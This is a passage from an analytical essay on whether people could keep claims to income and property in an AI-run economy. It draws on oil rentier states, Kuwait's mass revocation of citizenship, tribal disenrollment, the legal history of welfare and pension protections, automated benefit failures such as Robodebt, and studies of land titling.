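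The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A rise in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the effect begins in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it begins in 1984. Countries nationalised their oil industries over several years and at different times, so no single start date is obviously right. Andersen and Ross say they can't prove that nationalisation was the cause. The end of the Cold War, for example, may have hurt dictators who relied on foreign aid more than those who relied on oil.

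I still expect most readers to find their account more convincing than a flat denial, because a state can't live on rents that somebody else collects.

*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the field, reports robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

The nationalisation argument implies that if AI companies kept their profits, governments would be in the position of oil states before the 1970s. A heavy tax on those companies, or a public fund that owned half of them, would give governments the kind of income that seems to have helped autocrats in oil states later.

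Andersen and Ross cite other studies finding that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. However, few democracies have depended on oil as heavily as Kuwait does. Venezuela, which had held competitive elections since 1958, lost its democracy under two presidents who controlled the oil money.

### Whether oil states leave their people poor

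*Position*, the 2026 paper that favours taxing AI use, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states where most citizens "live in abject poverty". This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both are in the top band of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. The UN's regional commission for western Asia estimated that about 14% of Saudi citizens and 10% of Omanis were poor in 2021, which is substantial for rich countries but far from a majority.

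Venezuela is a better example. According to a household survey by the Andrés Bello Catholic University in Caracas, about three-quarters of the population lived in extreme poverty in 2021, and a little over a third in 2024. But poverty had fallen during the oil boom of the 2000s, and Venezuelans became this poor when the oil income collapsed. Prices dropped, the state oil company's output fell steeply after years of mismanagement, the United States imposed sanctions, and the economy shrank by roughly three-quarters, so the government could no longer pay for the many things it had promised.

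Equatorial Guinea would have been a much better example for the paper. Oil gave it the highest income per person in sub-Saharan Africa, yet about 77% of its people were below the national poverty line in a 2006 survey. In 2014 the president's son agreed to give up a Malibu mansion worth about $30 million to settle an American corruption case.

### What people can claim in four oil states

Oil states differ partly because some have much more oil per citizen than others. Before the war with Iran in 2026, Kuwait pumped about 2.5 million barrels a day. At $75 a barrel, that is worth about $44,000 a year for each Kuwaiti citizen. Nigeria's 1.5 million barrels a day come to about $180 a year for each Nigerian, so even a perfectly fair government couldn't support people on oil alone. The table compares them with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Norway.

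| | What the law promises citizens | What depends on favour or connections | What foreign residents get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | Health care, schooling, housing support and food rations | The better public jobs; treatment abroad; occasional gifts from the emir | Work under a sponsor; health insurance they must pay for |
| UAE | Health care, schooling and income support for poorer citizens | Land, debt relief and senior posts | Residence that usually depends on a job or an investment; private insurance |
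| Norway | Pensions, health care, and sickness and disability benefits | Very little | Mostly the same as citizens, though a full pension takes 40 years of residence |
| Nigeria | Food, shelter and pensions, which no court will enforce | Public jobs, contracts and scholarships | Very little |

The political scientist Michael Herb argues in *The Wages of Oil* (2014) that Kuwait's elected parliament made the country very different from the UAE, despite their outward similarities. After Iraq claimed Kuwait in 1961, the ruling family needed its people's support and accepted a constitution that gave parliament real power. Most employed Kuwaitis work for the state, so their deputies defended public jobs and salaries and blocked projects that would mainly have benefited business owners.

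The UAE's rulers faced no such parliament, so they were free to turn Dubai into an international business centre. Citizens are now only about a tenth of the UAE's population. Emiratis have become rich, but Herb doubts that they would have voted to become such a small minority in their own country. Some people hold an Emirati passport without the "family book" that proves full citizenship, and they may not qualify for the benefits that come with it.

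Even in Kuwait, people had no right to much of what they received. Voters went to "service deputies" for help in getting a job or medical treatment abroad. In 2011 the emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, and more than a year of free basic food. Citizens could not have sued for the money or food, or counted on getting either again.

Norway had elections, courts and a working tax office long before it found oil in 1969. Its benefits are set out in statute, and anyone the welfare agency turns down can appeal to a specialised tribunal. The agency still makes serious mistakes. In 2019 it admitted that it had misread European rules for years and that courts had wrongly convicted dozens of people of benefit fraud, some of whom had gone to prison. Those convicted could clear their names because the law had allowed what they did.

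Norway is a less useful model for an AI-run economy than it looks, because its government never stopped relying on taxes from its citizens. Norwegians pay substantial taxes on their wages and a 25% tax on most purchases, and the state saves much of the oil money in its sovereign wealth fund.

Nigeria's constitution directs the state to provide suitable food and shelter, pensions and unemployment benefits for all citizens, but another section bars the courts from enforcing this. For decades, the benefit from oil that most Nigerians noticed was cheap, subsidised petrol. President Bola Tinubu announced the end of the subsidy in his inaugural speech in May 2023, and pump prices more than doubled within days. Local officials also issue certificates stating that a person's family comes from the area, and Nigerians without one can be shut out of state jobs and scholarships in the town where they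 were born.

### The people who do the work

The treatment of foreign workers in the Gulf counts against the argument that being needed protects people. At a hearing in August 2026, a member of a UN committee said that Kuwait's 3.2 million migrant workers make up around 70% of the population and 85% of the labour force, according to UN Geneva's summary, *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination Note Kuwait's Recent Reforms* (2026). These workers need their employer's approval to change jobs, and since July 2025 those in the private sector have also needed permission to leave the country. The committee asked about reports that Kuwait had forcibly deported around 40,000 migrants in 2025. Kuwait's delegation replied that the country deported people only in grave cases and after careful consideration.

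Kuwait would stop functioning without its migrant workers, yet they have far weaker claims than citizens, whose labour private companies hardly use. One explanation is that Kuwait needs migrants as a group but can replace any one of them, and that they can't easily organise. Citizens have had votes, relatives in the ministries and a recognised place in the country. Citizenship seems to have counted for more than economic usefulness. That is encouraging for people who expect to lose their jobs to AI, as long as nobody can take their citizenship away.

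### Kuwait takes citizenship back

Kuwait has been revoking people's citizenship since March 2024. The Newsroom Initiative, an independent group that tracks decrees in the official gazette, had counted 71,059 cases by April 15, 2026, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*. That is 4.6% of Kuwait's 1.545 million citizens.

Later press reports bring the total to at least 74,000. ARY News' *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees* lists 172 people on April 19 and 316 on May 7. The gazette listed another 2,192 in June, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Strips Citizenship from 2,192 Individuals* (2026), and 415 more followed in October, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026). Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026), published on December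 6, reports the most recent batch, of 33 people.

Official figures are lower and older. The interior minister gave a total of close to 50,000 in August 2025, and the government stopped announcing regular figures the next month, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026). An academic who spoke anonymously to New Lines Magazine gave a much higher estimate of 250,000 to 300,000, which includes wives, children and grandchildren whose citizenship came through someone on the lists. That would be between a sixth and a fifth of all Kuwaitis, but an anonymous estimate is much less certain than the count of named cases.

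Kuwait's government says it is revoking the citizenship of forgers and of people with a second nationality, which Kuwait forbids. It set up a hotline for informers and allowed DNA tests as evidence. But New Lines Magazine found that most of the people listed as losing their citizenship had obtained it legally. The largest group is women who became Kuwaiti by marriage, many of whom had given up another nationality to do so. Within about two months in the winter of 2024–25, 31,703 of these women lost their citizenship. Others had received citizenship for "exceptional service", including a well-known singer and an actor, or were children of Kuwaiti mothers and foreign fathers.

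Neither wealth nor living abroad protected people from losing their citizenship. The October list included the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar. In July 2026 a decree removed the citizenship of five activists in exile, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* (2026).

People on the lists have almost nowhere to appeal. ADHRB's *Kuwait's citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026) explains that a decree in force since April 13, 2026 treats decisions about nationality as sovereign acts, which sharply limits what courts can review. The New Arab's *UN rights office 'concerned' as Kuwaitis lose citizenship* reports that more than 14,000 people had applied to a grievance committee. But the committee only sends reports to the Council of Ministers, the body behind the revocations,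 according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Citizens' rights continue to deteriorate as government escalates stripping of nationality*.

### From a right to a favour

Citizenship in Kuwait brings free health care and education, public employment, subsidised housing and utilities, interest-free marriage loans and monthly food rations, according to The National's *Foreign-born women stripped of Kuwaiti citizenship to retain benefits, ministry says* (2025). Stockwood (2026), in *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*, reports that people who lose their citizenship and have no valid identity document are cut off from banks, pensions, schools and hospitals, and have extreme difficulty exercising their property rights. Kuwait told a UN committee that people who lose their citizenship return to their previous nationality, and that it continues to provide basic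 services to those who can't.

The government has treated the women naturalised by marriage more gently. It kept paying the salaries of those with public jobs but moved them to annual contracts, according to Arab Times' *3,701 individuals stripped of Kuwaiti citizenship* (2024). In August 2025 a ministry promised these women all the benefits and services citizens get if they had "regularised their status", which meant complying with the revocation of their citizenship.

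The legal basis for this is a 2024 amendment under which the Cabinet "may, by decision, retain some of these rights or benefits" if it thinks the public interest requires it (Arab Times, *Kuwait grants retirement to women affected by citizenship revocation*). A woman might therefore collect the same salary and see the same doctor, but have only informal access to things she once had a right to. The interior minister has said that only women with a clean "security file" would get their privileges back. Most of the women New Lines Magazine approached agreed to an interview but later withdrew or asked for their testimony to be deleted.

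bne IntelliNews suggests that the government wants fewer people to support because its budget is under strain. That may be part of it, but a government mainly trying to save money would hardly have kept paying so many of the people it removed. The timing points more to politics. The emir dissolved parliament in May 2024, and the number of revocations began to climb rapidly that October. Under the amended law, only Kuwaitis "by origin" can vote or stand for parliament, and the descendants of naturalised citizens count as naturalised forever.

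Kuwait was just as dependent on oil when its rulers were widening citizenship, so oil alone can't explain the change. In the 1960s and 1970s a member of the ruling family, Jaber al-Ali, registered large numbers of Bedouins as citizens by origin because he wanted their votes in parliament. After the Iraqi invasion of 1990, the rulers extended political rights because they thought it would give them legitimacy in another crisis. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, the government paused its weekly lists of revocations, then revoked the citizenship of more than 2,000 people within days of the ceasefire. The longer history fits Kulveit and colleagues' claim that rulers take more care of people they need, though the wartime pause may only mean that officials were busy.

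### Tribes that share casino income

Disputes over who belongs can also start among the people who share the money. Since 1988, a federal law has let Native American tribes run casinos and, with an approved plan, pay part of the profits to their members. Some tribes have since removed members, a practice called disenrollment. David and Shelly Wilkins counted nearly 80 such tribes in *Dismembered* (2017), and estimates of the number of people removed reach about 10,000. Few can challenge their removal in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978) that federal civil rights law doesn't generally let people sue a tribe over its membership rules.

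People who share a fixed pool of money have an incentive to exclude others. If 1,000 members split $100 million equally, each gets $100,000. If they remove 130 members, each of the rest gets about $115,000. Adding a member only shrinks everyone else's share, whereas in an economy that runs on work, a new member usually adds to the total.

The Pechanga Band in southern California best fits this explanation. It ended the membership of about 130 adults from one extended family in 2004 and about 100 from a second family in 2006, when each adult member received more than $100,000 a year in casino payments. The band removed the second family even though an anthropologist it had hired concluded that their ancestor belonged to the band.

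But the Nooksack Tribe in Washington State, with a far smaller casino business, spent years removing about 300 people in a dispute over ancestry and control of the tribal council. Tribes also expelled people before there were casinos, and most of the more than 200 tribes that now run them haven't carried out mass disenrollments. The evidence, mostly case histories, suggests that large payments make existing feuds more dangerous, but it doesn't establish how often they start new ones.

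A tribe's own courts can reverse the loss of membership. In 2016 the appeals court of the Confederated Tribes of Grand Ronde in Oregon restored the membership of dozens of descendants of a chief who had signed one of the tribe's treaties. A published rule for who gets paid can also protect people. Alaska pays its oil dividend to residents who meet such a rule, so their neighbours can't vote to exclude them individually.

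### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

A government with oil revenue doesn't need to tax wages, but it still needs people to run the courts, collect the rubbish and guard the palace. In Kuwait, citizens hold most government jobs and serve in the army. The UAE introduced conscription for men in 2014, and Kuwait brought it back in 2017. Gulf rulers therefore still need their citizens as officials and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end this need.

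Some rulers have tried to rely less on their own people for force by recruiting foreigners. Bahrain, whose Sunni royal family rules a largely Shia population, recruits many of its police from Pakistan and other countries. It used them against mass protests in 2011, when Saudi troops also came to help. The same year, *The New York Times* reported that Abu Dhabi was building a battalion of about 800 foreign soldiers with the help of Erik Prince, founder of the security company Blackwater, and that its possible tasks included putting down revolts. Foreign troops are probably the closest thing today to an automated army, but they expect to be paid, and they can refuse an order or go home.

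Oil states also depend on other countries for customers and, in some cases, for defense. People elsewhere work, earn money and buy the oil, and an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. When Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, it cut Kuwait off from its export market. If AI did nearly all the work everywhere, a government would have no foreign economy of working people to sell to, and perhaps no foreign government would still answer to its own people.

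The comparison is too pessimistic in another respect. The Gulf states were monarchies before they had oil money, while many of the countries likely to earn the most from AI already have elections, independent courts and laws that give people a right to benefits. Norway had all of these when it found oil and has kept them, but it still needed its people's work. There is not yet an example of an oil-rich democracy that stopped needing its people's work.

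## How promises of public payments have held up

Governments that still needed their people's work have long promised money to those too old, ill or unlucky to earn it. They kept some of these promises through depressions and wars but broke others in fairly ordinary years. The legal form of a promise explains part of the difference, and who received the money explains much of the rest.

### Benefits as property

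By the 1960s a growing share of Americans' wealth came from the government, through pensions, welfare, public jobs, defence contracts and licences. The Yale law professor Charles Reich called all of this "largess" in *The New Property* (1964). Some of it was very valuable. A New York taxi licence that had cost its first holder very little sold for more than $20,000, because the city had stopped issuing transferable ones.

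Courts still often treated largess as a gift that the state could withdraw or grant on any condition it liked. Reich worried more that this made people dependent than that it made them poor. Owners can do as they like within the bounds of their property unless the government can justify interfering, but people who live on largess have to justify themselves to the government. He thought the framers of the Constitution had understood this danger, and quoted the line that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will".

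He wanted legislatures to attach only conditions relevant to a benefit's purpose, and agencies to hold fair hearings before taking a benefit away. He also wanted benefits such as welfare and old-age insurance to be "vested", so that a government would revoke them only as a last resort and might have to pay compensation if it did. People often needed these benefits, he wrote, because of forces beyond their control, including changes in technology. In a footnote he mentioned a committee that had just called for a guaranteed income for every American, working or not, because of the "cybernation revolution".

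### The right to a hearing and the power to repeal

New York City stopped Juan DeJesus's relief payments because he refused counselling for drug addiction. He said he didn't use drugs. The city resumed the payments the day after he filed a complaint, which became part of the case the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Under the city's rules, people could object in writing before their payments stopped, but could appear in person and question witnesses only afterwards. The state was supposed to hold that hearing within ten working days, but the Court learned at oral argument that it didn't keep to the limit.

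The Court ruled that the hearing must take place before benefits are cut off, because someone with no other means would have nothing to live on while waiting for it. In a footnote citing Reich, it suggested that welfare might be more like property than a gift. Resnik (2020) notes in *Constituting Security and Fairness* that the decision turned parts of Reich's argument into law.

The larger part of his argument did not become law. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court had already ruled that workers have no "accrued property rights" in Social Security. Ephram Nestor moved to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913, and he and his employers paid into the system for 19 years. He had belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, when membership was legal. Congress later made past membership a ground for deportation and stopped the pensions of people deported on that ground.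 Nestor was deported in 1956 and lost his pension.

In Flemming v. Nestor (1960), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government could stop paying Social Security benefits to Ephram Nestor, who had been deported for past membership in the Communist Party. The majority contrasted Nestor with the holder of a private annuity, who has a contract, and pointed out that Congress had reserved the right to change any part of the Social Security Act. A court could intervene only if a change was "patently arbitrary". The legal scholar Charles Reich called this a new feudalism, because people held their benefits on conditions that could include loyalty to the state.

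The majority argued mainly that Congress needs room to adjust a pension system because the system has to run indefinitely on forecasts that will turn out wrong. This is a serious argument, and it is stronger in an economy that AI is changing quickly, but the same power also lets Congress cut pensions.

After these two decisions, welfare and Social Security had roughly the same legal protection, but Congress treated them differently. In 1996 it abolished Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main programme in *Goldberg*, and wrote into the replacement that no family was entitled to assistance. The number of families getting cash fell from about five million in 1994 to a little over two million in 2000, partly because of a strong job market.

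When Social Security ran short of money in 1983, Congress raised the full retirement age from 65 to 67, phased in over about four decades. It also taxed some benefits and delayed an increase in payments by six months. Congress has never made a general cut to the monthly cheques of people already retired.

The law was about the same, so the difference was probably political. More than 40 million people received Social Security in 1996, and most were voters who had paid in, whereas welfare went mainly to poor mothers and their children. David Super's *A New New Property* (2013) argues that procedural rights have been "largely ineffectual", especially for people on low incomes, who never got the security that Reich wanted for them.

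### Alaska's dividend

The contrast between the two programmes suggests that a payment is safest when it goes to everyone. Alaska's dividend is a test of this, because nearly every resident gets the same amount. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues, including oil royalties, into a Permanent Fund. The state can invest this principal but can't spend it without another amendment. Dividends, which began in 1982, are paid from the fund's income, which has no such protection.

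By statute, Alaska takes 21% of the Alaska Permanent Fund's net income over the last five years and divides half of that equally among eligible residents as a dividend. In 2016 the formula produced about $1.362 billion for dividends. But oil prices had collapsed, the state had no income tax or statewide sales tax, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of the money. Each eligible resident got $1,022, down from $2,072 the year before.

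A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, without yearly budget approval or the risk of a governor's veto. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution generally forbids reserving revenue for one purpose, because its framers wanted politicians to weigh every programme against the others each year. The court found that the amendment exempted money going into the fund from this rule but not money coming out, so the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding".

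Alaska's dividend had always needed a new vote each year, but few Alaskans could have guessed this from watching the payments arrive. For more than three decades, it looked like a payment that would continue until somebody repealed it. The legislature had voted the money every year since 1982, and in 1994 the court itself had described the transfer as automatic.

The table shows the later payments and the formula amounts. The payments up to 2019 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, and the latest comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The formula amount for 2016 is the total before Walker's partial veto, divided by the number of people paid. The formula amounts for 2019 and 2026 are estimates by Brad Keithley, a campaigner for full dividends, in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important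 part of Alaska's response* (2026) and *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026).

| Year | Paid to each resident | Under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 | About $2,100 |
| 2019 | $1,606 | About $2,910 |
| 2026 | $1,200 | About $3,900 |

Alaska's legislature passed a bill setting the 2026 Permanent Fund dividend at $1,200, including $200 for energy costs, according to The Cordova Times' *$1,200 PFDs coming beginning Oct. 1* (2026). The dividend formula is still in state law. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reported that the 2025 dividend was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation.

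Walker said he cut the dividend to preserve future dividends (Associated Press, 2017). That was a reasonable explanation in 2016, when the state was spending far more than it took in. But the legislature kept paying less than the formula amount long after the emergency.

Alaskans have used their votes to defend their dividends from the Alaska Permanent Fund. In a 1999 advisory ballot, more than 80% opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. In 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised full dividends, and they re-elected him in 2022. He proposed a dividend of about $3,900 for 2025, but the budget is written by the legislature, which also had to fund schools and roads.

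A smaller dividend spared Alaska's legislators from taxing incomes, and it hit the poor hardest. A family of four got about $10,800 less in 2026 than it was promised under the formula, whether it earned $30,000 or $3 million. Legislators in an AI-run economy would face a similar choice between taxing the people who own the machines and cutting everybody's payment. Alaska's experience suggests they may cut the payment even if nearly every voter receives it.

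In June 2026 Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed ending Alaska's dividend with a final payment of $10,000, as Stone (2026) reported in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*. Invested at 5%, that payment would earn $500 a year, less than half of even the 2026 dividend.

### Accounts in people's own names

The Permanent Fund belongs to the state, but giving each person an account would not necessarily stop a government from taking the money. In 1994, Argentina let workers put their compulsory pension contributions into individual accounts run by private companies. By 2008 the accounts held roughly $30 billion. That October, with markets falling and the government short of money, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner proposed taking them over, and Congress agreed within about a month. More than nine million account holders got a claim to a state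 pension instead. Argentine inflation passed 200% in 2023, and state pensions fell well behind it.

Hungary pressured people to give up their private pension accounts. In late 2010 Viktor Orbán's government announced that anyone who kept one would earn no further state pension. About 97% of the three million account holders had given up their accounts by the deadline at the end of January 2011. The government used the assets to reduce its debt and pay for current spending.

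In February 2014 Poland made its private pension funds hand over 51.5% of their assets, mostly government bonds, which the state then cancelled. Savers got a matching entry in the state pension system's books. The Constitutional Tribunal upheld the transfer in 2015 on the grounds that the money had always been public. The law had forced people to contribute, and they couldn't withdraw the money before retirement or hold it outside an approved fund.

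In all three countries the government replaced an asset with a promise that a later legislature could change. Savers got something in return, but no government paid them the market value in cash.

These prominent cases are part of a wider pattern. The International Labour Organization counted 30 countries that wholly or partly privatised their compulsory pensions between 1981 and 2014, and found that 18 had reversed the change at least in part by 2018. Some of the 18 only redirected new contributions and did not take existing savings.

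Chile, which started the trend toward private pension accounts in 1981, still has them. They survived its return to democracy, large protests in 2019 and a pension reform in 2025. Politicians did drain the accounts during the pandemic, but by letting savers withdraw about $50 billion in three rounds.

Poland and Hungary did not take ordinary brokerage accounts. This suggests that shares are safer if people chose to buy them and can sell them at any time. Compulsory savings in a few large funds are easier for a government to take, because it has to order only a handful of managers to comply and can say that the money came from a public scheme. Some plans for universal basic capital would create savings of this kind, because the state would give people shares that they may not sell. But even voluntary savings have not always been safe in a severe crisis. Argentina froze bank deposits in 2001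 and then converted dollar accounts into pesos at well below the market rate.

### Pensions that survived

Some public promises have held when breaking them would have been much cheaper. Illinois owed its public workers over $100 billion more in pensions than it had saved, so in 2013 the legislature cut future pension increases. Under the state constitution, these pensions are a contract whose benefits "shall not be diminished or impaired", and in 2015 the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously struck down the cuts. It rejected the argument that a financial emergency let the state break the rule.

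Michigan's constitution protects public pensions in almost the same words as Illinois's, but this did not fully protect retirees in Detroit. The city went bankrupt in 2013, and a federal judge ruled that pensions are contracts and can be cut in bankruptcy. Most retired city workers lost 4.5% of their monthly pension and all future cost-of-living increases, while retired police and firefighters lost only part of their increases. The cuts would have been deeper if foundations and the state hadn't put up money, partly to save the city's art collection. Illinois's promise was more secure than Detroit's because states, unlike cities, can't go bankrupt.

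Latvia's economy shrank by more than a tenth in 2009. As part of an international bailout, its government cut old-age pensions by 10%, and by 70% for pensioners who also had jobs. That December the Constitutional Court annulled the cuts and ordered the government to repay the money. The court didn't accept that an agreement with foreign lenders could override people's rights.

Germany probably comes closest to what Reich wanted. Its public pension system dates from 1889 and has survived two world wars and four changes of regime, though the hyperinflation of 1923 made the payments almost worthless for a time. In 1980 the Federal Constitutional Court held that pension rights count as property under the constitution. Parliament may trim them only if it shows a good reason.

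Most of these protections rest on past work. Germany's court treats a pension as property partly because the holder paid contributions, and it doesn't protect welfare the same way. Illinois's clause covers people who worked for a public employer. The adults in the household from the first section might have such a claim, but their child, who will never earn a wage, couldn't build one. A legislature could write an equally strong guarantee for people who had never worked, but courts would have to enforce it without the argument that the recipients had earned it.

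### Sound claims and faulty systems

A person with a valid claim can still lose the money because of the system that administers it. This happened under three governments that automated their checks on benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme sought to recover overpaid welfare, Michigan's MiDAS computer system ran unemployment insurance, and the Dutch tax office used an algorithm to look for fraud among parents who claimed help with childcare costs.

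| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the system decide? | It spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and raised a debt if this exceeded what the person had reported | It looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records, sent a questionnaire, and could find fraud with no official involved | It scored claims for risk, and officials investigated those with high scores |
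| How many people did it hit? | About 433,000 | Around 40,000 | More than 40,000 parents |
| What was the error? | Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, not on the average | It took a mismatch or a missing reply as proof of fraud | Officials treated small mistakes as fraud, and foreign nationality raised the risk score |
| How long did redress take? | About four years, from full launch in 2016 to refunds in 2020 | About four years for most refunds, and nine for a damages settlement | Over ten years for the earliest victims; payments were still going out in 2025 |
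| Who forced it? | Two women with legal-aid lawyers, then a class action | Claimants, a trade union and a legal charity, through the courts | A parents' lawyer, journalists and members of parliament |

Robodebt wrongly spread people's annual income evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her A$26,000 for the year averages out to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system calculates that she failed to report A$1,000 each time she claimed. To clear herself, she would have to produce payslips that could be six years old.

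Reich described property as a rule about who has to justify themselves. Robodebt put that burden on the people it accused of owing money, which left them in a worse position in this respect than people accused of a crime. The government claimed about A$1.76 billion that it had no right to and collected A$751 million of it.

People could appeal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The department didn't challenge his rulings, which weren't public, and kept sending letters to other people. It gave up only in November 2019, when it conceded Deanna Amato's Federal Court case. A hearing of the kind *Goldberg* requires can correct one person's file without stopping an agency from using the same faulty rule on hundreds of thousands of others.

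Michigan's claimants had a right to a hearing too, but many never learned that they needed one. MiDAS often sent its questionnaire to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work. If no answer came within about ten days, the system could automatically rule that the person had committed fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit on top of repayment, so someone accused of wrongly collecting $5,000 owed $25,000 before interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed about 40,000 fraud findings that the system had made alone and found that 85% were wrong. Officials had taken some part in another 22,000 or so, and 44% of those were wrong.

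The Dutch tax office used to demand back a whole year's childcare benefit if a parent had missed a signature or underpaid a small part of the bill, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. For years the courts made things worse by upholding these demands, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required them. In October 2019 it ruled that the same law did not. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 on an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. The government resigned the next month, though Mark Rutte won the election that followed and stayed on as prime minister.

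More capable AI would probably have made fewer of these mistakes. It could have asked employers for payslips and read every one. But Australian officials got payslips from employers before Robodebt, and the government dropped this step because it was slow and expensive. An agency that wants to save money could give more capable AI an equally bad rule to follow.

AI could also have helped the victims, since any competent adviser would have spotted the averaging in minutes, but the victims would still have needed someone with the power to make the agency stop. Clerks' objections to bad rules, which Kulveit and colleagues worry would disappear in an automated state, had little effect in these cases. Colleen Taylor, who worked on Robodebt, warned the head of her department in 2017 that the scheme was raising false debts. The same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax office, advised it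 to compensate a group of parents it had treated wrongly. Her managers set the advice aside, and parliament didn't learn of it until 2020.

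## What a legal title adds to possession

Robodebt took money from people who had a legal right to it, whereas millions of people in poorer countries have kept homes, plots and market stalls for decades without any legal right to them. Their experience is the best available evidence on how people fare with access alone. Some governments have given titles to some squatters but not to their neighbours, which lets economists measure what a formal claim adds.

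### Dead capital

The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto made the best-known case for titles. His first book, *The Other Path* (1986), argued that red tape kept Peru's poor outside the law. His researchers took 289 days to register a small clothing workshop in Lima, paying bribes only when they had to. Ronald Reagan praised the book, and it led the United States to support property reform in much of the developing world, according to Priest's *The Emergence of Property Rights*.

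In *The Mystery of Capital* (2000), de Soto argued that the poor already own a great deal but can't use it as capital. He estimated that people in developing and formerly communist countries held $9.3 trillion of land and buildings without legal title, which he called "dead capital". The owner of an untitled house can live in it but can't mortgage it or easily sell it to a stranger. De Soto thought that with a title, the owner could borrow against the house, put the loan into a business and earn more.

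Economists had an older and simpler argument for titles, which is that people won't spend much on a house that somebody else may take. If this is right, a title should lead to better houses even where nobody will lend.

### A land invasion in Buenos Aires

Comparing people with and without titles usually proves little about a title's effect, because families who get one tend to be richer or better organised to begin with. In *Property Rights for the Poor*, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2010) found a case where luck determined who got a title.

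In 1981 about 1,800 families, organised through a Catholic chapel, occupied wasteland on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. They thought the state owned it, but it consisted of 13 private tracts. In 1984, after Argentina returned to democracy, the province passed a law to buy out the owners and give the plots to the squatters. The owners of eight tracts accepted the government's price, and squatters on their land received titles from 1989. The owners of the other five sued for more money. One case ended in 1998, and the squatters on that tract got titles too. The other four cases were still unresolved when Galiani and Schargrodsky wrote. Whether a family had a title therefore depended on how the landowner, with whom it had never dealt, responded to the government's offer.

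The main comparison covers families who arrived before the owners made that choice. To date the arrivals, the survey asked people where they were living when Diego Maradona scored his "Hand of God" goal in June 1986, because Argentines were likely to remember it. The table shows the main results from 2003 and, for schooling, 2007.

| | Families without a title | Difference a title made |
|---|---|---|
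| House has good walls | 50% | Up 20 percentage points |
| Floor area | 68 square metres | Up 8 square metres |
| People in the household | 6.1 | Down by about 1 |
| Children aged 18 to 20 who had finished secondary school | 26% | Up 27 points, but only in families with early titles |
| Family has ever had a mortgage | 0% | Up 4 points, but only in families with early titles |
| Household income | 375 pesos a month | No significant difference |

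Titled families didn't own more refrigerators or televisions than their neighbours, so they probably didn't improve their houses just because they felt richer. Their households were smaller mainly because fewer siblings, in-laws and grandchildren lived with them. Galiani and Schargrodsky suggest that people without a title find it harder to refuse a relative who wants to move in, and rely more on relatives and children to support them in old age. A securely owned house can replace some of that support.

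Families who got their titles early also had fewer children afterwards, which may be why their children stayed at school longer. The figure for finishing secondary school comes from a small group of young adults and is one of the statistically weaker results.

The title improved on a form of possession that already worked fairly well. The families without titles had kept their plots for more than 20 years without paying rent or property tax, and half of them had built solid walls.

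### Credit without wages

De Soto's main prediction failed in Buenos Aires. Only 4% of the families with early titles had ever taken out a mortgage, and a title made no difference to other kinds of borrowing, formal or informal. About 94% of all the households surveyed were still below the official poverty line.

Galiani and Schargrodsky offer several explanations. Argentine lenders wanted borrowers with formal jobs, high wages and some time with the same employer. Evicting a poor family after a default might cost more than the plot was worth. The law also barred the families from selling for ten years, which made the land less useful as security. Many people may not have wanted to risk their home to fund a business.

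All except the sales ban would probably still apply in an economy without wages, and the first would apply to everyone. A family with no income can still borrow against its house, but because it can't repay the loan, borrowing is mostly a slow way of selling the house.

Peru offers a much larger test. Between 1996 and 2003, its government ran the developing world's largest titling programme for urban squatters, giving titles to more than 1.2 million households. Field (2007), in *Entitled to Work*, estimated the effect of titles from differences in when the programme reached each region and how strong households' rights already were. Titles led people to work substantially longer hours, and an earlier draft of the paper put the increase at about 17% for the average squatter family. People also moved from working at home to working outside it, and adults took over work that children had been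 doing.

The usual explanation for why titles raise employment is that an untitled family has to keep somebody at home to guard the plot. The Buenos Aires study found no effect on employment, perhaps because those squatters had less reason to fear losing their homes while they were out.

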